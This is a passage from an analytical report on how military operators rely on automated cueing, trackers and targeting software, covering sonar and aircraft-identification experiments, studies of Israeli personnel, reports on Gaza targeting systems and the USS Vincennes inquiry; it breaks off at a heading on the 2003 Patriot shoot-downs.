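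An operator may also stop searching because the software seems to have checked everything already. Often this is roughly true, but an unmarked area of the screen can also contain an object that scored just below the threshold or is of a type the software doesn't detect, and the sensor may not have covered the area at all. In their sonar experiment, Smith and colleagues had participants look for three types of object and told them that the software was trained to cue only one. Operators without that information could easily take a lack of marks as evidence that all three types were absent.

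Experience does little to correct misplaced confidence in the software. An operator who investigates a false alarm learns of the machine's mistake within a minute or so. If operator and machine both miss a target, usually nobody finds out, and the watch seems no different from one with no target. After a hundred watches that seemed uneventful, the operator is more confident in the software, and some of that confidence may rest on undiscovered misses.

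### Leaving the tracker's mistakes alone

Software can also make an error, without warning, on something the operator has already found. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, report two of the Canadian laboratory experiments behind McFadden's later summary. Participants tracked up to eight simulated vessels. Every 40 seconds the screen showed a new list of signals, including about six false ones, and participants had to match the real signals to the vessels. They could do this by hand or assign any vessel to an automatic tracker.

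Eight people, five of them military, took part in the first experiment. The researchers varied how much of the surrounding area the tracker searched, producing three versions that correctly followed 53%, 70% and 78% of the targets assigned to them. With no working tracker, participants kept up with 66% of targets. The three versions raised this to 80%, 89% and 92%, so people and trackers together did better than either alone in every case. Participants made their last action in each 40-second cycle at 35 seconds on average when they worked by hand, and before 20 seconds with the best tracker.

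The operators had time to check the tracker, but some of them didn't. When two vessels passed close together, the tracker sometimes swapped their signals. In the scenario with the clearest examples of such crossings, the four operators who relied most on the best tracker left its mismatches uncorrected on 10.9% of targets, compared with 2.3% for the other four. With the least reliable tracker, the figures were 1.3% and 0.2%.

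Heavy users gave the tracker more targets, which must account for some of this gap. An uncorrected swap also counted as an error at every later update, so a few lapses could produce a large percentage. With only four people in each group, the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the swaps were often visible as a strange kink in a vessel's path, and a score on the screen showed the tracker's performance. In a later summary, McFadden said operators missed errors mostly because they were hard to see. But McFadden and colleagues attributed these errors to inadequate monitoring, and the spare 20 seconds supports that explanation.

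Without the tracker, the operators who relied on it most followed about 20 percentage points fewer targets than the others, but with it the two groups did about equally well. A commander who looked only at the total would see the weaker operators catching up but miss that they were leaving more of the tracker's mistakes uncorrected.

In the second experiment, 20 people used a tracker whose reliability changed halfway through, either from 89% to 60% or from 60% to 89%. Seventeen of them used it about as much after the change as before. They may not have noticed the change, but their behavior may also have been sensible. They could easily pick up any target the tracker dropped, and with eight targets to follow, heavier use of the tracker generally meant that it tracked more of them, even at 60% reliability. The same habit would be less sensible with software that fails without alerting the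 operator.

### When most alarms are false

Lowering the machine's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which the operator has to deal with. McFadden and McManus, in *Comparison of Performance on a Simulated Target Tracking Task*, found a version of this trade-off when they let the software add targets to the display. Misses fell, false alarms rose, and neither the hit rate nor the response time changed.

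Operators who have dismissed many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, or become less willing to respond at all. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and Wickens with a simulated drone, in which people responded to alerts less quickly and accurately when the system often raised false alarms. The reaction is understandable, since most of the alarms in the ship example were false, but an operator who dismissed them all would ignore every hostile aircraft the classifier had detected.

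Responding to an alarm too late can do as much damage as rejecting it. An operator who checks every alarm in turn may reach the real one after the missile has arrived, which also counts as a miss.

In the formula for the team's miss rate, lost responses to correct cues (r) have a large effect because they apply to all the targets that the machine finds. With a machine miss rate of 10%, each percentage point added to r raises the team's miss rate nine times as much as a point added to u. Suppose that lowering the threshold cuts the machine's miss rate from 10% to 5%, which would appear as an improvement in a test of the machine alone, but the extra false alarms raise r from 5% to 15%. Even if the operator searches unmarked areas as well as before (u = 20%), the team's miss rate rises from 6.5% to about 15%.

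The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number, although the evidence is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid's errors on easy targets reduced people's trust in it and reliance on it, even when it made no errors on difficult ones. They also cite a luggage-screening experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which people detected threats more accurately when the false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing like the threats. These findings may be compatible, because a screener can quickly dismiss a false alarm on a hairdryer and continue searching, but still trust the machine less.

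### Twenty-four hours of sonar images

Smith and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Health Research Center, tested cueing on people trained to search sonar images of the seabed. They analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel who did this task while staying awake for about 24 hours. The images came from practice missions, and the researchers had added realistic targets to them. Each dataset contained five primary targets, the type that mattered most in that session, and five targets of two other types. The software marked each possible primary target with a dashed circle, and participants accepted or rejected it. They also rated their confidence in every object they reported.

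Everyone did four sessions, starting at about 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. Every session had cueing except one of the first two.

| | Rested, no cueing | Rested, cueing | After midnight, cueing | Next morning, cueing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong cues accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
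| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Trust in the cueing (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Cueing did not help rested participants find more targets. The standardised difference was 0.02, practically zero, and the analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect. Smith and colleagues write that cueing at first slowed the work and increased false alarms, but their evidence for the extra 14 minutes was weak and their test of false alarms favoured no difference.

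The rejected cues may explain why cueing showed no benefit. Participants rejected about one correct cue in five, four times the rate in the invented example. If an operator also misses 20% of unflagged targets, the team misses 20% of all targets however good the machine is, which is close to the participants' miss rate without cueing. The Navy has not disclosed how reliable the cueing was, and Smith and colleagues did not report misses on uncued targets separately, so u remains unknown. Nothing in the totals suggests that participants neglected the unmarked seabed, but with only five primary targets per session, most of them cued, such neglect would be hard to detect.

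Detection held steady through the night and participants worked faster, although they rated themselves very sleepy by morning and a model based on their wristband data put most of them in the range for impairment. The experiment cannot show whether cueing was the reason, because nobody did a session without it while tired. In an earlier experiment by the same group, similarly trained people kept up their performance overnight without cueing. Smith and colleagues therefore think expertise and practice are more likely reasons.

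Participants' judgement of the machine and of themselves did change. Trust fell by a medium-sized amount between the rested session and the last one (a standardised difference of 0.57), but participants did not reject a larger share of cues. The tired sessions always came last, so fatigue, hours of seeing the software's mistakes, or both could have caused the fall.

Participants' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether their calls were right. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative and 1 means it perfectly separates right calls from wrong ones, the average fell from 0.75 to 0.70, a standardised difference of 0.43. Participants were as confident as before in their correct detections, but their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5. On real missions, these ratings help decide what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a suspected threat. A tired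 operator could therefore find as many targets as a rested one but direct more of the follow-up effort to false alarms.

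## When operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice

In the overnight sonar experiment, trained personnel rejected about a fifth of the software's correct cues and accepted about a quarter of its wrong ones. These figures alone don't show whether the participants trusted the software too much or too little, because even sensible reliance on an aid produces some errors. To find out, researchers must first determine how often participants would have been more likely to be right by deferring to the software.

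### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose an operator and a classifier each decide separately whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the two make their errors independently. Let a be the classifier's accuracy and h the operator's. The classifier is right and the operator wrong in a(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in (1 − a)h of them. When they disagree, the probability that the classifier is right is therefore:

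a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

For a classifier with an accuracy of 80%, the results are:

| Operator's accuracy | Chance that the classifier is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | 79% |
| 77% | 54% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |

An operator who is right only slightly more than half the time should nearly always defer to this classifier. One who is right 77% of the time gains very little by deferring, and one who is right 95% of the time should usually overrule it.

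The assumption of independent errors matters less here than it did for combining evidence from two ships. If blurred images mislead both the operator and the classifier, they will disagree less often, but the more accurate of the two will still be right in most disagreements.

The assumption that both answers are equally likely matters much more. In the earlier example, one track in 200 was hostile. If the classifier calls such a track hostile and the 52% operator calls it friendly, the chance that it is hostile is below 2%, assuming each is as accurate on hostile aircraft as on friendly ones. The operator should treat the track as friendly, even though the classifier is much more accurate. The consequences of each mistake also matter, because a 79% chance of being right may justify sending a fighter to look but not firing a missile.

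Average accuracy also hides how much accuracy varies between aircraft. Suppose the operator who is right 77% of the time sees 60% of aircraft clearly and gets 95% of those right, but can only guess at the other 40%, which are obscured. If the classifier is 80% accurate on both clear and obscured aircraft, an operator who always defers to it gets 80% right, while one who defers only on the obscured aircraft gets 89% right.

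Even this sensible operator misidentifies 11% of aircraft, including 8 percentage points from following wrong advice on obscured aircraft and 2.4 from rejecting right advice on clear ones. Researchers therefore can't prove bias by counting such errors unless they also know what a well-informed person would have done.

### Learning how accurate the classifier is

Operators rarely know how reliable an automated aid is. The manufacturer's figure may come from tests in other waters or better weather, so they have to learn from experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examined this learning using data from three earlier experiments with 240 students at the University of Western Australia.

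Each student sorted simulated vessels into six types by following written rules. They chose a type and rated their confidence, then saw the software's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student estimated the probability that the software's next classification would be correct. In most conditions, the software's reliability changed without warning. In one, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. In another, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered.

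On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true reliability and never fully caught up with it. The software's most recent performance had a large effect on them. A simple model of learning called the delta rule produces both patterns:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the software was right and 0 if it was wrong. Combat systems use the same arithmetic to update a track's position, and the learning rate involves the same trade-off as the tracker's gain. Suppose the software's reliability falls from 95% to 55%. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate would average 79% after ten more vessels and 60% after forty. With a learning rate of 0.3, it would average about 56% after ten, but a single mistake would cut an estimate of 95% to 67%.

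Strickland and colleagues describe a refinement of an older model that gave every past outcome equal weight. The older model described some people well, but others changed their estimates faster than it predicted. The refined model runs a slow learner and a fast learner side by side. It normally uses the slow learner's estimate and switches to the fast learner's when the software's results become surprising enough.

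Giving recent outcomes more weight can be sensible, since a classifier may get worse when the weather changes. But a few recent outcomes are weak evidence. Software that classifies 75% of vessels correctly has about a 22% chance of getting six or fewer of the next ten right, and about a 24% chance of getting nine or ten right. After ten vessels, an operator could easily mistake it for mediocre or excellent software.

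Unlike most operators, the students also learned the right answer after every vessel. An operator without that feedback might judge a classifier by how often it agrees with them. In a two-way choice, an operator who is right 52% of the time will agree with a perfect classifier 52% of the time and with a worthless one 50% of the time, a difference too small to notice. For an operator who is right 77% of the time, the figures are 77% and 50%. The least accurate operators, who would gain most from a good classifier, are therefore the least able to recognise one.

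### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured how people respond to right and wrong advice in a single task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed an online experiment. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This group had done the same task in 2022, as part of Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

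Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten scored rounds with a 10- or 7-second limit and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

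The main error rates come from the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one feature could be completely hidden, so participants could not verify the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

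The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice score. Its figures are about twice those in the second row, mainly because the denominators differ. The 3.9% and 9.0% in the second row are shares of all rounds, including those with right advice, where nobody could make a commission error. The regression used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, as a random choice between right and wrong would produce, the raw counts give 7.8% and 18.0%, very close to the regression's figures. The higher figures better measure how often wrong advice misleads people.

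The figures for rejecting right advice are more misleading. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 supposed rejections are 89% of those 258 rounds. Cadets got 77% right in practice, so they can hardly have started with the wrong answer that often. Most of the 229 must be rounds where the cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both cadets and civilians were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts do not support this, because they include people who had no reason to change their answer. The similarity of 44.4% and 45.1% is also weak evidence that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, without distrusting the system.

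A rough adjustment suggests that the cadets took right advice fairly well. They changed to the right answer in about 29 of the 258 rounds. If they were as accurate in those rounds as in practice, their first answer was wrong in about 59, so they accepted roughly half of the corrections they needed. The same calculation for the public gives about one in five, which would make the public the more averse group. The estimate for the public is less reliable, because their practice scores were close to chance and their accuracy may have improved in the scored rounds.

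Rejecting the advice was also the better policy, although participants had no way of knowing this. If advice is right half the time, someone who is right 77% of the time should expect it to be right in only 23% of disagreements.

### Whether training protected the cadets

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All cadets get some instruction in working with AI. The best evidence for the explanation is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

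In this experiment, advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right than the others. The cadets' behaviour therefore shows that they respond to claims about reliability, a habit that would help them only when the claims are true.

Skill is a simpler explanation for the cadets' lower error rate. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who recognises the tail of an enemy aircraft can ignore a wrong recommendation without knowing anything about AI. An adviser with 80% accuracy would be right in 54% of its disagreements with cadets and 79% of its disagreements with the public, so a sensible member of the public would have more reason to defer to it than an equally sensible cadet.

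The regression adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, which is some evidence against this explanation. But five practice rounds are too few to measure skill well. If all the cadets had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, and the actual figure was 23. For the public, the corresponding figures were 22 and 25. Most of the variation within each group was therefore probably luck, and adjusting for such noisy scores can fail to account for much of the real difference in skill between the groups.

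The groups differed in other ways too. AI tools became much more familiar between 2022 and 2025, and Kahn and colleagues accept that this explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI. They argue the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task did not change. But participants' ideas about what an "AI algorithm" can do may have changed, and those ideas affect how people treat its advice. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and came from one institution in one country. Of the cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a small course bonus.

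Knowledge of AI is part of the training explanation, but the evidence for its effect is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people with the least knowledge of AI reject its advice, people with a little trust it too much, and people with more become better calibrated. In the comparison with the cadets, however, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. A regression that tests only for a steady rise or fall could miss the proposed pattern. The original survey also included few experts, since only 25 of its 9,000 adults answered both knowledge questions correctly.

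Attitudes to AI were a poor guide to behaviour. Cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, yet civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask officers whether they trust AI. One such survey, published by Brookings, covered senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Its results contradicted the assumption that service members trust AI automatically, but they do not show how those officers would respond to a wrong label.

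A stronger test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI advice and test everyone afterwards. It would also need to measure omission errors, in which an operator misses something because the system did not flag it. This experiment could not measure them because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A cadet who resists wrong labels on single aircraft might still neglect the unmarked part of a radar display.

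### When people can see for themselves

Advice should matter least to people who can easily check the answer. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, report experiments from 2024 that fit this expectation. Participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes, designed with help from staff at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and chose whether to shoot. In some scenes, a commercial system called Athena AI detected, tracked and labelled what was on the screen. The others had no labels.

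The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices, at least in straightforward scenes where participants were confident in what they saw. In a shorter article for the Australian Army Research Centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that people often argue that AI will significantly improve military decisions. They conclude that some of this optimism may be unfounded, and that some of the ethical worry is premature.

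The deference formula may explain why the labels had so little effect. If a participant can tell a person from a vehicle 99% of the time and the software can do so 90% of the time, the software will be right in only 8% of their disagreements. When they agree, the label adds almost no information.

Labels such as "person" and "vehicle" only classify objects. Software that claimed to identify combatants might influence people more, because they would find its answer harder to check. Ordinary labels might also have more influence in smoke, at dusk or at long range. A non-significant result in easy scenes can't rule out an effect in hard ones, or a small effect that would add up over thousands of decisions.

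### Israeli personnel approving strikes

An officer who approves an air strike often can't see the evidence directly and has to judge the source. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested how much the source matters in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed intelligence about simulated targets. The intelligence came from either human analysts or AI, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

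*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers describe the gap as algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

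The lower approval rate for strikes recommended by software is an error only if participants rejected strikes they should have approved, or had good reason to think the software was at least as reliable as the human officers. In the aircraft task, by contrast, every answer was right or wrong, so researchers could count errors.

The link with collateral damage could also arise without any special dislike of machines. Suppose participants expect a human officer's report to be right 90% of the time and the software's report 85% of the time. They might approve a strike on an isolated target if they are at least 70% sure of it, but want to be 88% sure if civilians are likely to die. They would then approve both sources' recommendations in the first case and only the human officer's in the second. A five-point difference in expected accuracy is enough to produce this pattern, and whether participants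 are right to expect that difference depends on how accurate the real software and officers are.

Participants may also have valued things other than accuracy. They might expect a human officer to notice details that the software cannot represent, or to take responsibility if the report is wrong. Legal scholars who worry about AI targeting would probably call this reluctance to rely on the software good judgement.

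Comparing how people respond to human and software advice can also miss excessive trust in both. If participants approved 75% of wrong recommendations from human officers and 70% of those from software, the comparison would show aversion to the software, even though participants approved most of its mistakes. To measure automation bias directly, researchers need recommendations they know are wrong and evidence that participants could have used to find the error.

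The effect of added detail is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier, 2026), explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment under the post adds that the second experiment showed participants three points of source data for each strike.

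The gap between the two sources could have closed because participants approved more of the software's strikes, fewer of the human officers', or both. More approvals would be an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified. A plausible explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, so researchers need to test explanations with both right and wrong advice.

According to the same reader, the source mattered, but men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. These differences could matter a great deal during a war, when anger at the enemy may be much stronger than in a survey.

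### What the reports from Gaza add

Press accounts of Israel's war in Gaza describe behaviour very different from the caution in these experiments. They mainly concern two systems: Gospel, which recommended locations to attack, and Lavender, which recommended people. Fortune (2024) summarises an investigation based on several Israeli intelligence sources, who said engineers had trained Lavender to recognise characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The training data also included some civil defence workers. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point it reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

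Fortune reports that Lavender was about 90% accurate and that human checks lasted only seconds. *Black Box Warfare*, which another reader quotes under Schneier's post, cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds each. At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 90% accuracy means that nine out of ten people on the list belonged there, about 3,700 did not.

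An officer with 20 seconds and no independent evidence about a person is in effect guessing, so by the formula, a 90% accurate system has a 90% chance of being right when the two disagree. Approving every name could therefore be the officer's best guess about each individual, but it would still put thousands of the wrong people at risk. The failure would be in treating 90% accuracy as good enough for an attack, or in allowing too little time for anyone to do better, rather than in the officer relying on the software more than its accuracy warrants.

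Kahn and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Elsewhere they say that if an army's procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm too much, the fault lies with the organisation, not with an individual operator's bias. Better training in automation bias would not correct such a procedure.

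The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the account of Lavender. In an April 2024 press report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, they said that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and described their information systems as tools for analysts. Sources in the same report who had worked on earlier wars said that staff used to discuss each decision to mark a person as a target before a legal adviser signed it off. They said that after 7 October 2023 commanders demanded a continuous supply of targets and the process became much faster.

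Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that these accounts agree that a human approves each target, but differ on how much analysis happens between the software's recommendation and the strike. The article suggests that the systems could be a useful starting point, much like a specialised search engine, if there were enough analysts to investigate every recommendation.

The dispute continued in late 2026. In September, the Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported the IDF's position. In November, Ben Daniel (2026) argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI had made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

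Some senior officers may not have known when they were relying on a machine. According to the NZ Herald, reports to the military's leadership did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or software. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* could be warier of AI because they knew the source. A commander who isn't told the source of a target can't apply extra caution to the software's recommendations, however much they distrust AI.

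### Why caution and rapid approval can both occur

The experiments and the reports from Gaza could both be accurate because they involve such different decisions. One difference is whether a person has time to check the advice. West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds to classify an aircraft, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, but when they received wrong advice in the easier rounds, they followed it only about 8% of the time. They could compare three visible features with a guide. An equivalent check of a name on a list would require reading intelligence files, which would be almost impossible in 20 seconds.

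When the stakes are high, doubt about the software can lead people either to hold fire or to attack. In a planned strike, rejecting a recommendation usually means losing an opportunity, so a person who has doubts can choose not to attack. On a ship that may be under attack, holding fire could get the crew killed, so doubt about a "friendly" label might lead them to shoot. The crew of the Vincennes attacked an airliner after supposedly rejecting the machine's output, though that account is disputed. The reluctance that Israeli personnel showed over collateral damage therefore might not protect civilians in air defence.

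People may also use the software differently as they gain experience with it, because mistakes they don't notice can give them false confidence in it, both in targeting and on watch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants who receive only ten rounds of advice, with the advice wrong half the time, have little chance to develop the habit of accepting it.

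Finally, the number of recommendations can rise so much that cautious people approve more strikes than before. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90% of the human recommendations but only 60% of the AI's, because they distrust the software. They would approve 90 strikes a year with the human-led process and 10,950 with the AI system. An experiment that compared approval rates would correctly show that the officers were more reluctant to follow the AI, but not that they approved more strikes.

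Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany consider this increase dangerous even when every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require an army to attack every target it can find. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find and strike them all, and software can remove that limit. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that a state determined to cause widespread destruction might do so without AI. But if one in ten of the 10,950 strikes approved each year hit the wrong target, there would be 1,095 mistaken strikes a year, about twelve times the total number of strikes under the older process.

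## How wrong identifications led to friendly and civilian aircraft being shot down

A crew under air attack may have only a minute or two to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and waiting for better evidence can get the crew killed. Official inquiries have examined how crews mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, British and American jets in Iraq in 2003, and a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in 2024. The identification software in these cases mostly followed written rules, and investigators traced none of the shoot-downs to a learned classifier. The cases therefore provide good evidence about how crews handle labels, shared tracks and faulty equipment in combat, but little about how accurate newer classifiers are.

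### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988, 27 minutes behind schedule. Iranian military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby and had received warnings of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

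Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Much of the report concerns IFF replies. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew said or did |
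| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | New track 47 nautical miles away, replying in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still replying only in Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II reply and a possible F-14; another operator tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
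| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and orders a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Officers hear reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The airliner never sent a Mode II reply. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF device that queried one area at a time. When the supervisor selected the airliner, the device queried the area around Bandar Abbas and kept querying it as the airliner flew away. The supervisor left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. The inquiry could not confirm the source of the reply, but considered this explanation plausible.

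The supervisor had attached a real but stray reply to the wrong track. The ship's main computers had not, since the tapes show only Mode III for the airliner. But American intelligence had linked the code in the stray reply to Iranian F-14s, and much of the room could hear the voice circuit that carried the report of an F-14.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

The identities on the displays, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14", came from the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry's report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on its radar. The inquiry therefore does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

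Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude, speed and course correctly. An airliner would climb steadily and reply in Mode III, but a fighter could do the same, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial air routes. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This supports the claim that the crew acted on spoken reports that contradicted accurate measurements, which is a weaker claim than the one by Kahn and colleagues. It is not a clear example of algorithm aversion, because the software never identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner.

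### Who could have stopped the engagement

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats occupied him until the aircraft was about ten miles away. One of the ship's guns had also jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment around the operations room.

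Rogers relied on an air-warfare officer sitting beside him, whose console showed the aircraft climbing. The officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the people making the reports. He was also responsible for radio reports to the task force. Rogers had reorganised the watch to put this experienced officer next to him, which left an inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence. Crist thought the change had removed a second check on the information.

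Another officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers, correctly, that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the report, but the "F-14" label stayed on the screen.

The task force commander told the Vincennes to warn the aircraft before firing, then agreed to the engagement. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's reports. His approval added little protection because he based it on the ship's wrong identification.

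The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. Two of the crew judged the aircraft to be an Iranian airliner and said they told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing them. The captain of the Sides considered it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. That made his judgement easier than Rogers', but it shows that a crew could read the available data correctly. The published timeline records no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes that the aircraft was an airliner.

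The Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings. Some went out on a military distress frequency and were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Others went out on the civilian distress frequency but did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Investigators thought the airline's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor that frequency. The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, although a pilot who had not heard the warnings would also have been silent.

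### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

The tactical information coordinator, who was passing track data to the officers, reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. The inquiry suggested that he might have confused the falling range with the altitude, or that stress had led him to distort the data to fit an expected attack, which psychologists call "scenario fulfilment". Liebhaber and Feher later found similar behaviour in experienced personnel, who explained away evidence against their first guess.

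*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives another explanation for the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending, from a 1992 thesis by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The Sides had reported it as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

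The inquiry said that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, but its own timeline partly supports Dotterway. At 06:52, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was then 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner doing 445 knots, when its actual speed was about 380. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, and the published record does not show that the coordinator looked at the other aircraft. A brief glance at it also would not explain why he kept reporting a descent.

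The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe noted that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and he doubted that the report was decisive. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe is right that an assumed enemy closing on the ship would have worried Rogers anyway. But Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, so an accurate report of a climb could have given him a reason to wait again.

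The large screen could not show him the aircraft's altitude live. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, who was an engineer in the mid-1970s at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers objected that display space was limited, that operators might have too much to read, and that the radar might not measure the change well enough. Jaffe was recalling the dispute almost fifty years later, but his idea has some independent support from Crowe, who recommended after the shoot-down looking into a way to mark aircraft as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Later decision aids also tried to meet this need.

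### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

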